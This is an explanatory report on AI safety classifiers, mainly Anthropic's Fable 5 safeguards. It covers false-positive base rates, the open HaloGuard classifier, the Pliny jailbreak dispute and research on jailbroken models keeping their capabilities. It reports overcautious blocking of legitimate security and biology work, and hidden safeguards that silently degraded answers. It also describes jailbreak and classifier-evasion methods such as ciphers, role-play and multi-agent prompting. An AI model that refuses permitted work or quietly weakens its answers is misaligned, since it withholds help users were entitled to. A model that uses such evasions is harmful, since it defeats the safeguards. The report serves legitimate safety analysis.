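Rules for chemical weapons are comparatively easy to write because hardly anyone has a good reason to make a nerve agent. Cybersecurity rules are harder to write because defenders routinely attack their own systems to test them. After restoring access to Fable 5, Anthropic published the four categories that it trains the model's cyber classifiers to distinguish.

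| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block every request |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-ins); writing exploits | Block until there are better controls on who gets access |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
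| Benign use | Fixing known flaws; analysing logs | Allow |

Even the prohibited category includes some things defenders do regularly, such as testing whether they can evade detection. Anthropic prohibits them because they help attackers far more than they help defenders and are common in real attacks.

Security professionals routinely do work in the high-risk category. A tester hired by a bank may ask for the same exploit as a thief who wants to rob it. They differ only in identity and authorisation, which the text of a conversation rarely proves.

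Users can easily lie about who they are, and if they paste in a letter of authorisation, the classifier has no way to confirm it with the client. If developers trained the classifier to accept such evidence, anyone with a forged letter could get any content in the category. Training it to ignore the evidence would block honest testers as well as thieves.

Anthropic in effect made the second choice when it decided to block the high-risk category on Fable 5. It checks identity outside the conversation, using verification programmes to decide who gets looser safeguards.

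The correct label can also depend on what other companies' models can do. Anthropic counts finding a software flaw as high-risk if other widely available models couldn't easily find it, and as low-risk if they could. When a competitor releases a better model, some requests should move from high-risk to low-risk, even though their wording hasn't changed. The classifier won't reflect this until someone retrains it. Anthropic has already changed the boundary between these categories once, and since September it has let all users of Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws.

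### Redrawing the line in biology

The large cut in Fable 5's biology blocks in August came from another round of the same training process, which took several weeks. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for feedback. It then produced new training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still flagged harmful and dual-use research.

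Fable 5 can now answer many more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. It still passes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, which is now Claude Opus 5. Anthropic gives two examples of why legitimate work in these fields is hard to separate from weapons work. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

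Blocking a question about lab results is a mistake that better training examples can help fix. But when the classifier blocks a professional virologist, it is doing what Anthropic trained it to do, so more training on the same rules wouldn't help. The virologist needs either a policy change or a way to prove who they are.

### Can outsiders reproduce the method?

Anthropic has published its method but not its classifiers. In July 2026, the company Astroware AI released two input classifiers that anyone can download, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters, along with a technical report, *HaloGuard 1.0*. These classifiers cover a much wider range of harm than Anthropic's, including weapons, fraud, self-harm and copyright infringement.

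The developers generated about 1.26 million examples from their constitution, which has 46 parts divided into 2,940 subcategories. Of these examples, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to something forbidden, and 17% are everyday requests.

The developers paired each harmful subcategory with a harmless counterpart that uses similar vocabulary. For example, both arsonists and fire investigators talk about accelerants. When the developers wrapped harmful requests in role-play or unusual formatting, they did the same to harmless ones, so that the classifier wouldn't learn to treat the wrapping as a sign of harm.

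An early version of the classifier was trained on harmful requests in other languages but no harmless ones, so it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly harmful.

The smaller HaloGuard model had an average F1 score of 90.9 out of 100 on seven public benchmarks, and the larger one scored 92.1. The best other open guard model in the comparison, which has 7 billion parameters, scored 87.0. HaloGuard's developers used the training portions of several of these benchmarks as style references and difficult examples, but excluded the test portions. This probably still raised HaloGuard's scores, though some of the competing models have had similar advantages.

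The smaller model wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. The technical report gives the larger model's false-positive rate as 3.5% in one place and 4.7% in another, so it isn't clear whether the extra size reduced false positives.

The developers also reviewed 1,420 of their classifiers' apparent mistakes and concluded that the benchmark was wrong in about half of them. For example, one benchmark counted a request for a world domination plan as harmful. But the developers judged these cases by their own constitution, and the benchmarks used different rules, so an F1 score partly measures how closely two organisations agree about what is harmful.

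HaloGuard did much worse in some languages. In the developers' multilingual tests, the smaller model flagged 69% of harmless prompts in South Asian languages such as Hindi and Tamil, and 63% in Southeast Asian ones. The larger model flagged 61% and 53%, respectively. The developers attribute this to having little training data in these languages.

HaloGuard shows that a small outside team can use a constitution and synthetic data to build a competitive filter for ordinary harmful requests. It is weaker evidence that outsiders can match Anthropic's resistance to jailbreaks, because HaloGuard doesn't check the model's answers and its benchmarks use fixed prompts rather than attackers who keep trying until something works.

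### What synthetic examples leave out

Prompts written by a language model tend to be tidy and explicit, while real users leave out context, make typos and switch languages mid-sentence. HaloGuard's developers tried to correct for this by imitating the length and tone of real prompts, but they acknowledge that they still only partly cover mixed-language requests. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to real traffic could improve Anthropic's classifiers.

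Training inputs can also be much shorter than real ones. HaloGuard was trained on inputs of up to 1,200 tokens, while the inputs in 1,000 exchanges that Sharma and colleagues sampled from Anthropic's Claude.ai averaged about 19,000. HaloGuard can split a long input into overlapping windows and check each one, but it may miss harm that only becomes clear when distant passages are read together. This limitation is less severe in Anthropic's method because its automated red-teaming can generate long, multi-turn attacks.

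Automated checks on the data can also fail. HaloGuard's developers found a Swahili refusal in their training data in place of a translation, because their filter only recognised refusals in English. In a trial with Amharic, a language model checking translations of harmful requests rejected 29 out of 30, although a manual review found them accurate. The developers turned off that check for several African languages.

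Synthetic data also reflects what the people who made it thought to include. Classifiers can generalise beyond their examples to some extent. Many of the synthetic jailbreaks that Sharma and colleagues' system stopped used disguises missing from the training data. But the same team designed both the training data and the test, and some of the disguises came from its own red-teaming, so the test may leave out attacks that an outsider would think of.

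### Feeding bypasses back into training

When someone finds a new bypass, the developer can add the missing content to the constitution, generate examples of the new technique, and retrain the classifier. Sharma and colleagues recommend first checking that the generated attacks get harmful answers from a helpful-only model, because training on poor attacks can make a classifier worse. They also recommend retesting the new classifier on older types of jailbreak, since it can improve on average while becoming more vulnerable to one type.

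The same loop can correct false positives. In early experiments, the researchers found topics that a classifier flagged too often, added them to the allowed list and retrained the classifier, which reduced false positives.

HaloGuard's developers describe a weekly version of this cycle. For four days, outside red-teamers attack an AI agent that the classifier protects, and over the next three days the developers retrain the classifier on the attacks that worked. They have not yet published results on how much the classifier improves from week to week.

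Retraining a classifier to block a new bypass requires new harmless examples as well as examples of the attack. If all the attack examples involve debugging code, the classifier may learn to treat debugging as suspicious. After Amazon's report, Anthropic retrained a classifier, which then flagged routine coding and debugging more often. Anthropic hasn't explained why, but a shortage of harmless examples similar to the new attack would have this effect.

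## How many harmless requests are blocked to stop the harmful ones?

Nearly everything people ask a chatbot is harmless, so even a very accurate classifier can block more harmless requests than harmful ones. Developers influence how many of each it blocks when they set its threshold. When missing a harmful request could lead to a weapon or a serious cyberattack, they usually accept many false positives to reduce that risk.

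### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests it thinks are probably harmless. It calls this band of requests a safety margin, and a request has to look very clearly safe to fall outside it. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

The margin compensates for imprecise scores. Suppose a dangerous request normally scores 0.9, but an attacker rewords it to score 0.6. A threshold of 0.8 would let the reworded request through, while a threshold of 0.5 would stop it. However, the lower threshold would also block every harmless request that scores between 0.5 and 0.8.

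A wide margin also means that a weak jailbreak may gain an attacker very little, because the first requests it unlocks were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic considers the technique that Amazon's researchers reported in June to be a weak jailbreak of this kind. With it, Fable 5 found software flaws that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could also find, and wrote code to exploit one of them. Every other model Anthropic tested could write such code too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. This supports Anthropic's view that the bypass was minor, but it also means the margin was keeping Fable 5's users from work they could have done with a weaker model.

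Another reason for the margin was that refining the biology classifier before launch would, according to Anthropic, have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months.

### Why most blocked requests are harmless

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the base rate, the share of all exchanges that are harmful. Suppose that 1 exchange in 100,000 is harmful, that the classifier detects 95% of harmful exchanges, and that it wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless ones. In 10 million exchanges:

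- 100 are harmful, and the classifier catches 95 of them
- 9,999,900 are harmless, and the classifier blocks about 5,000 of them

That is about 53 harmless exchanges blocked for each harmful one caught. In general, if b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the number is

f × (1 − b) / (d × b)

Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter most.

| Assumption changed | Harmless exchanges blocked per harmful one caught |
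|---|---|
| None | 53 |
| Detection rate of 99% instead of 95% | 51 |
| False-positive rate of 0.38% instead of 0.05% | 400 |
| 1 exchange in 1,000 is harmful | 0.5 |
| 1 exchange in 1,000,000 is harmful | 526 |

The number of harmless exchanges blocked for each harmful one stopped depends heavily on the base rate (the share of all exchanges that are harmful) and only slightly on how well the classifier detects harmful ones. Developers can't measure the base rate directly because they don't know how many harmful exchanges their classifiers miss.

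The average ratio also understates how many harmless exchanges are blocked for each of the last few catches. Suppose lowering the threshold raises detection from 95% to 99% and the false-positive rate from 0.05% to 0.5%. The classifier then catches 4 more harmful exchanges and blocks about 45,000 more harmless ones, or more than 11,000 for each additional catch. A developer might accept that for nerve agents, but it would be hard to justify for ordinary hacking questions.

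In the original example, about 98% of the flagged exchanges are harmless. A single flag is so weak as evidence against a user that a developer who closed accounts after one flag would mostly punish innocent people.

False positives fall unevenly on users. If 1% of all exchanges concern biology or chemistry, and all the false positives are among them, an overall false-positive rate of 0.05% means that 5% of those exchanges are wrongly blocked. A working chemist may then be blocked every day, while someone who uses the model to plan travel never is.

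### The measured rates

The 2025 version of Constitutional Classifiers refused 0.38% of production traffic, or about 1 exchange in 260. Cunningham and colleagues write that this refusal rate and the computing the system needed made it less practical to deploy. Their January 2026 system flagged 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. Red-teamers also found it harder to break than the other systems in the study, so the lower rate did not come simply from raising the threshold and missing more attacks.

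Both figures count everything the classifiers flagged, including any exchanges that really were harmful, so they are not quite false-positive rates, but they are probably close if harmful exchanges are as rare as developers assume. The 0.05% comes from the shadow deployment, where no one could respond to a refusal by rewording the request, as users of a live system might.

For Fable 5, Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This looks a hundred times worse than 0.05%, but the two figures have different units. A session can contain many exchanges, and one flag is enough for the whole session to count. If a session had 100 exchanges, and each had an independent 0.05% chance of a flag, the chance of at least one flag would be

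1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

So the same classifier could produce both numbers. This doesn't show that Fable 5's classifiers were as precise as the January system, because real sessions vary in length and flags cluster. A virologist may trigger many flags in one afternoon, while most other people trigger none.

| System | Reported rate | Unit | Subjects covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 Constitutional Classifiers | 0.38% | Share of production traffic | Narrow weapons-related content |
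| January 2026 system | 0.05% | Share of production traffic, in shadow deployment | Narrow weapons-related content |
| Fable 5 at launch | Under 5% | Share of sessions with at least one trigger | Cybersecurity, most biology and chemistry, distillation |

The difference in subjects would prevent a direct comparison even if the units matched.

### Corrections since the launch

Anthropic has used the same 85% figure for its best-known correction to describe two different quantities. In August 2026, it announced that biology-related fallbacks had fallen by about 85% across its products. In September, *Made with Fable 5.1* applied the figure to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both can be roughly true if such requests made up most of the fallbacks. Neither figure is much help in judging the effect on professional biologists, whose research questions still go to another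 model.

Fable 5.1 brought a similar correction in cybersecurity. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards than with Fable 5's previous safeguards. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that allowed the model to look for flaws in source code. The policy change helps users as much as a better classifier would, but it doesn't show that the classifier got better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

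According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, the model's classifiers blocked significantly fewer purely defensive security sessions than Fable 5's did. The sessions came from a sample of security-related use of two older models. In a separate test, Fable 5.1's classifiers still caught the harmful requests. The classifiers seem to have become more precise, though a language model decided which sessions counted as defensive.

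Fable 5.1 still blocked more defensive work than Claude Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5, two less capable models with lighter safeguards. Anthropic wants to block requests to find flaws in compiled programs, but Sonnet 5's lighter safeguards missed some of them. Anthropic says it kept a wider margin on Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking. If the company keeps widening the margin for stronger models, each one will need a more precise classifier just to keep false positives from rising.

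False positives can also distort measurements of a model's abilities. When the safeguards intervened during a task in OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer use, Anthropic scored Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 zero on that task. In most of its other tests, an older model finished the task instead. The company thinks these interventions probably lowered the published scores.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) refers professionals who need more than Fable 5.2 currently allows to the company's recently expanded programmes for verifying users.

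### What researchers and engineers object to

Complaints about Fable 5 began as soon as it was released. SC Media reported that it was blocking security researchers' harmless tasks, and cited Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security group. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called the biology and cybersecurity filters "quite sensitive" and potentially frustrating, but said Anthropic applied them consistently. According to Constantin, the blocking had become a running joke by August, and some users had seen sessions stop mid-task.

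Fable 5 also launched with safeguards against using it to develop frontier language models, and these acted without telling the user. Fortune (2026) describes sharp criticism from much of the AI research field, including safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic. Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and made these safeguards visible, with flagged requests falling back to Opus 4.8.

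In an explanation quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic says that a visible safeguard takes longer to get right because it has to withstand probing, while a hidden one can have a narrower target and cause very few false positives. The company warned Fortune that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

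In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (November 2026), a senior product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in his own product. It found a problem that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards blocked the fix. He eventually used openly downloadable models such as GLM 5.3, which confirmed the problem, helped him repair it and checked the repair.

By Anthropic's own rules, the classifier made a mistake here. Anthropic lists fixing simple or already identified flaws as benign use, and says blocks in this category are likely false positives. The engineer also complains that Claude won't help him check whether published attack code could be adapted to work against his own services. That block is probably intentional, because Anthropic classes writing exploits as high-risk even when defenders do it.

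He argues more broadly that criminals can avoid classifiers entirely by downloading a model with its refusals removed, so the safeguards mainly hold back people who follow the rules. Etay Maor, a threat-intelligence executive at Cato Networks, made a related point to SC Media, calling Fable's protections "speed bumps rather than barricades". He thought slowing attackers down was valuable, but that the most determined ones would probably keep testing until they found another way in.

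### What only the strongest models can do

Developers reply that an open model is no substitute if it can't do the dangerous task. Anthropic applies the same logic in its rule on finding flaws, which depends on what other widely available models can find. On this view, the fact that GLM will fix a simple bug has little bearing on whether Fable should write a sophisticated exploit for anyone who asks.

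Anthropic's tests give this reply some support. In one, models had to turn known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 98% of 250 attempts, compared with 52% for Opus 5. But in a test that began with finding flaws in open-source programs, both models found one in about 79% of attempts. Mythos 5.1's advantage was in exploiting flaws, which fits Anthropic's decision to let Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code but not write exploits. The tests compared only Anthropic's models, so they don't show how far ahead of open models Mythos 5.1 is.

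Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the new models' system card on an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 for difficult biology-related tasks. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. Of 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how new an idea was.

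The reply is convincing for the most dangerous requests, but it doesn't justify blocking the one-line fix, which needed no rare ability. Anthropic's only reason to block requests like that is that its classifier can't reliably separate them from dangerous ones, so the margin should shrink as classifiers improve.

### Checking the person as well as the request

A developer can also block fewer harmless requests by finding out who is asking. Anthropic does this through a Cyber Verification Program for defensive security work and a Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists. Each loosens the safeguards only in its own field.

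Vetting changes the base rate in the earlier calculation. Harmful requests should be rarer among verified penetration testers than among everyone who asks for an exploit, so the developer can safely allow more of the testers' requests.

Vetting also reduces the number of honest requests that strict blocking stops. If 10 of 1,000 requests for exploits come from attackers, blocking all 1,000 stops 99 honest requests for every harmful one. If nine-tenths of the honest requests move to a verified programme, the public model receives 99 honest requests and 10 harmful ones, so the ratio falls to about 10 to 1. But an attacker who passes the vetting or takes over a verified account also gets the looser safeguards.

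The engineer's complaint illustrates what verification demands of an honest user. He would have to hand over an identity document, wait several business days for an answer that may be no, and give up any exemption from Anthropic's data retention, which worries him because his code is confidential. This may be reasonable for a professional tester who needs the access every week, but an engineer with one line to fix would spend much longer on the application than on the repair.

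Access has also depended on where people work. When Fable 5.1 came out in September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain US organisations, and Anthropic was still negotiating wider access with the US government. A hospital laboratory in another country could have had an equally good reason to use Mythos 5.1 but been unable to get access.

Anthropic also gives defenders some of these abilities through Claude Security, a product with a narrower purpose that scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. It runs on Mythos 5.1, but customers don't get direct access to the model, so they can't simply ask it to write an exploit. It is available to all Claude Enterprise customers, but that doesn't help someone who maintains a small project alone.

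## What is the difference between defeating the classifier and defeating the model?

A jailbreak has to get past both the classifier and the main model. If a harmful request gets past the classifier, the model may still refuse it, and if an attacker persuades the model to answer, the classifier may still stop the answer partway through. Reports of jailbreaks often leave out which of the two failed.

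### Four possible outcomes

Call a model willing if it would write the harmful answer with no classifier running. The classifier either passes the exchange or fires, meaning that it flags it. A harmful request can then end in four ways:

| | Classifier passes | Classifier fires |
|---|---|---|
| Model willing | The user gets harmful help | The system blocks the exchange or hands it to a weaker model |
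| Model unwilling | The user gets a refusal | The system stops a request that the model would have refused anyway |

The model's harmful help reaches the user only when the model is willing and the classifier passes the exchange. The probability of this is

P(harmful help) = P(willing) × P(passes | willing)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the last term is the chance that the classifier passes an exchange when the model is willing to help. In Anthropic's 2025 test with synthetic jailbreak prompts, P(willing) was 0.86 and P(harmful help) with classifiers was 0.044. Dividing 0.044 by 0.86 gives about 0.05, so the classifiers missed roughly one in twenty of the prompts the model would have helped with.

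Multiplying the separate failure rates of the model and the classifier gives the wrong combined rate if their failures are correlated. Suppose a model complies with 20% of a set of attacks and the classifier misses 5% of the same set. Multiplying gives 1%. But if the classifier misses 15% of the attacks the model complies with, 3% of the set gets past both. At worst, the model complies with every attack the classifier misses, so 5% gets past both and the model's refusals add no protection beyond the classifier's.

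A false story in the conversation can mislead both the model and the classifier, so an attack that defeats one may be more likely to defeat the other. But Anthropic trains its classifiers to flag attempts to set up a code with the main model, so a coded request that gets past the model's refusals may be easier for the classifier to catch than a plainly worded one. Without testing the whole system, a developer can't know whether multiplying the rates at which attacks defeat the model and the classifier gives too low or too high an estimate of how often they defeat both.

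What the model does also affects a classifier that reads its answers. When the model refuses, there is no harmful answer to flag, so the classifier may be right to pass the exchange. Counting every such pass as a miss would make the classifier look worse than it is. Exchanges in which the model complied are a more informative test of the classifier.

Against skilled attackers, the classifier seems to matter more than the model. Cunningham and colleagues compared two classifier systems guarding different Claude models. They doubted that the difference in models affected the comparison much, because earlier work had found that the strength of the whole system depends mostly on its classifiers. This makes sense if an experienced red-teamer can nearly always make the model willing, since P(willing) is then close to 1 and the outcome depends almost entirely on the classifier.

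Refusals still stop people who ask plainly or give up after a few attempts. They are also the main real-time protection on subjects the classifiers don't cover, which for Fable 5 include most ordinary crime.

### The June 2026 dispute over Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Shortly afterwards, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have "liberated" it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny credited prompting methods involving multiple AI agents and posted screenshots as evidence. Pliny said the model had given useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives.

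Pliny also published what was supposedly Fable 5's system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic had not confirmed that it was authentic. Even a genuine copy wouldn't show that Fable 5 had given anyone dangerous help, though it might help someone studying the safeguards.

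Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. In its view, a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like bioweapon development or a sophisticated cyberattack. Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing despite its refusals, which the company called a longstanding weakness of nearly all large language models. The classifiers run separately from the model, so they were still in place.

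The company also disputed the examples, saying that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. A wider review of recent usage had found no evidence of anyone getting past the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content.

Critics were not persuaded. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a short post by the security expert Bruce Schneier, called Fable 5 the "supposed safe version" of Anthropic's Mythos model. It said that within days someone had bypassed the restriction on creating cyberattacks, and it didn't discuss Anthropic's reply. Commenters disagreed. One thought it was hubris for any developer to call a product safe and secure because it had passed the developer's own tests. Another thought the bypass didn't mean much, because Pliny seemed to have needed many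 tricks and experience that hardly anyone else has.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "jailbreak". It usually means getting past the model's refusals, even on a subject that no classifier covers. Anthropic used a narrower definition that includes only defeats of its strongest safeguards. Pliny could therefore have jailbroken the model in the usual sense without defeating the classifiers.

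The screenshots about psychological manipulation could only show that the model's refusals had failed, because that subject wasn't among the areas Anthropic said its classifiers covered at launch. But the classifiers were supposed to send most chemistry requests, including harmless ones, to Claude Opus 4.8 at launch. If Fable 5 itself wrote any of the chemistry answers, the classifiers may have missed something inside their safety margin. That would be a gap in coverage, but a small one if the information was already public.

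Outsiders could check some of this by reading the screenshots, searching public sources for the same information, and seeing how Fable 5 responded to their own requests. A complete recording of Pliny's sessions could have shown whether Fable 5's fallback notice appeared, but a screenshot can easily leave it out.

Outsiders couldn't see the classifiers' scores or confirm which model had written each output. The reply reported by SecurityWeek didn't identify the outputs that supposedly came from elsewhere. Fallback to Opus 4.8 might explain them. Outsiders also couldn't repeat Anthropic's review of usage, and a bypass that gets past the classifiers might also get past a review that relies on similar tools.

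The absence of a notice didn't rule out action by a safeguard either, because Fable 5's safeguards on AI development were hidden at launch. These safeguards, which were unrelated to weapons or hacking, deliberately weakened the model's answers. According to Fortune, Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

The screenshots are reasonable evidence that Pliny could get around Fable 5's refusals, which Anthropic didn't really deny. They are much weaker evidence that the classifiers failed on the dangerous requests they were built to stop. But the best evidence for Anthropic's side was in its own records, so the public mostly had to take its word for it.

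An outside test the following month was more favourable to Fable 5. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. The safeguards on Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. These results can't settle what happened in June, partly because Anthropic had changed its cyber classifier before the test in response to the separate report from Amazon's researchers.

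### The answer also has to be good

A willing model and a passing classifier give an attacker an answer, but the answer may be wrong. Many jailbreaks make the model's task harder, because it has to work out a disguised request and sometimes disguise its answer too. The resulting drop in quality is called capability loss, or the jailbreak tax. Including it adds another term to the formula:

P(useful harmful help) = P(willing) × P(passes | willing) × P(good answer | willing and passes)

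Researchers usually measure capability loss with harmless questions that have known answers. They ask the questions normally, ask them again through the jailbreak, and compare the scores. This avoids producing and checking dangerous material, but it assumes that the jailbreak reduces the quality of harmful answers about as much as harmless ones.

Cunningham and colleagues tested how two evasions that had worked against the older input and output classifiers affected Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The model normally answered 74.2% correctly, but its score fell to 32.3% with one evasion and 49% with the other.

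The questions have four options each, so guessing would score about 25%. Opus 4 normally scored 49.2 percentage points above guessing, but with the more damaging evasion it scored only 7.3 points above, losing about 85% of its advantage. With the other evasion, it lost about half of that advantage.

These losses would have made the answers much less useful to someone who couldn't tell correct answers from incorrect ones. But the difference between the two evasions worried the researchers. If one evasion can preserve much more of the model's ability than another, attackers can probably find others that preserve even more.

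Quality also affects how researchers count successful jailbreaks. In their red-teaming, Cunningham and colleagues had language models write a list of criteria for each dangerous question and grade the answers against it. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as the answer from a model without safeguards. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions. A vague answer that met too few criteria didn't count, even if the model had stopped refusing. However, this method mainly measures detail, and a detailed answer can still contain mistakes that would make an attempt to use it fail.

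### Stronger models lose less

Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether capability loss still protects newer models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026). They collected 28 jailbreaks from the company's bug bounty programme, expert red-teaming organisations and published research. Nineteen used ciphers to hide the request, and the others used methods such as role-play or text designed to override the model's instructions.

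The researchers tested the jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten phrasings and kept the best score, because an attacker would look for the phrasing that gave the best answers.

Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the study, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy (20.4 percentage points). Claude Opus 4.6, set to reason for as long as possible before answering, lost an average of only 7.7% (7.1 points). These figures include lucky guesses, so the loss of real ability was somewhat larger.

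Even while jailbroken, Opus 4.6 scored higher on every set of questions than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. So an attacker might get better answers from a jailbroken strong model than from a weaker model that cooperates fully.

The main reason seems to be that stronger models are better at reading ciphers. In transcripts from three of the models, accuracy was closely related to whether the model had decoded the question correctly. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. Jailbreaks without ciphers reduced accuracy only slightly on any model stronger than Haiku 4.5.

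The loss also depended on the task. Averaged across the models, it was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of reasoning, but only 12.0% on a set of biology questions that mostly test recall. Zhu and colleagues suggest that handling a complicated jailbreak leaves the model less capacity for reasoning, and that small errors then build up across steps. They didn't test this explanation directly, and they call the pattern suggestive because they had only five sets of questions, which also differ in other ways.

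Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If a jailbreak lowers accuracy on each step by 7.7%, from 95% to 87.7%, that chance falls to about 7%. The real effect could be smaller, because a user can ask again and compare the answers, and a model working as an agent can sometimes correct its own mistakes.

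A preliminary experiment in the same study found a much larger loss on an agentic task, in which the model had to carry out work rather than answer a question. A selection of the jailbreaks lowered the performance of a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%, so the 7.7% figure may be too low for long projects.

However, the average loss over 28 jailbreaks doesn't show how much accuracy a successful attacker would lose, because most of the jailbreaks in the study don't get past current classifiers. The researchers tested this by combining each jailbreak with 25 harmful biology requests and running the exchanges through Anthropic's latest deployed classifier. Some complicated ciphers often got through, but they reduced the model's accuracy by about a third, which is the trade-off a defender would hope for. But the strongest evasion in the study got 92–100% of the requests past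 the classifier on three protected models and reduced their accuracy by less than 5%.

Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to rely on capability loss in a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use). A developer should assume that a jailbroken model keeps its abilities unless tests with the same model, jailbreak and task show otherwise.

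The advice is sound even though the study covers only Claude models and substitutes harmless questions for harmful ones. A developer who wrongly assumes that evading the classifier greatly reduces the model's ability will underestimate the danger, and one strong evasion with almost no loss of ability is enough to undermine that assumption. The researchers also expect future models to retain more of their ability, and Anthropic has released considerably stronger models since Opus 4.6.

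### Telling a refusal from a block

To find out which safeguard stopped a request, a tester has to look at how the system responded. A refusal is ordinary text written by the model, usually with some explanation. A block comes from the service around the model and may appear as an error, an empty answer or a notice that another model has taken over.

When a block comes before the answer begins, a tester can't tell whether the model would have complied, so both cases in the "Classifier fires" column of the table look the same from the outside. If the service halts an answer partway through, the text already on the screen may show that the model had started to comply. Otherwise, the tester can find out only if the developer turns the classifier off.

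Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *RefusalBench*, which tested 19 models on protein design requests. The main test had 141 requests in groups of three. The requests in each group had the same task but different target proteins, ranging from a harmless human protein to a toxin or a protein from a dangerous pathogen. As a check, the researchers also wrote 15 requests that any well-aligned model should refuse, and sent each one five times.

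All four Claude models in the test scored 100% on the check, but the service reported every refusal as content filtering. The scores therefore do not show whether the models themselves would have refused, and they do not measure Claude's safety training.

In the main test, the researchers labeled each refusal by its reason, and 99.8% of the 2,223 refusals from Claude models were labeled "safety policy". They take this as a sign that the refusals came from a filter with a few standard responses rather than a model reasoning about each case. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because their rules automatically gave that label to responses returned as filtered.

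A smaller experiment that varied the system prompt, the instructions at the start of the conversation, is more convincing. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for two Claude models, but by between 26.7 and 86.7 points for three models from other companies. Whether a model itself refuses often depends on how the developer describes its role, while a filter for dangerous biology should be less sensitive to that description. Weidener and colleagues conclude that their results for Claude describe the whole service customers use, not the model's weights alone.

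The distinction matters to anyone trying to fix unnecessary refusals. In the same test, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of the requests about harmless human proteins, compared with 33.3% for Opus 4.6. Both refused every request in the highest-risk group, so the extra refusals brought no measurable gain there. Anthropic could retrain a classifier without changing the model if the classifier caused the extra refusals, but it would have to change the model itself if the model's safety training caused them.

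Companies that compare models have begun to report the distinction. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduces a Safety Index that combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which checks whether models still refuse when common jailbreak techniques are used. The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns. Models score higher for refusing harmful requests and for answering similar harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would get the highest score.

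Besides calculating an overall score, Artificial Analysis separates refusals by the model from refusals by the API, the interface through which software reaches the developer's service. It tests proprietary models through their developers' services, with whatever classifiers those services use. It runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own computers without safety classifiers.

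Testing proprietary models with their classifiers and open-weight models without them realistically reflects what a determined user would face, since someone who downloads a model can leave the classifiers out. But a proprietary model can then score well because a classifier stops requests that the model would have answered, while an open-weight model has only its own refusals. A business that runs an open-weight model behind a guard model such as Llama Guard could have a safer service than you would expect from the model's score.

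## Why does conversational context get past a classifier?

A classifier often has less information or capability than the model it guards. It may receive only part of the conversation, or it may receive all of it but be too weak to work out what the text means. In both cases, the main model can understand and answer a request that looks harmless to the classifier.

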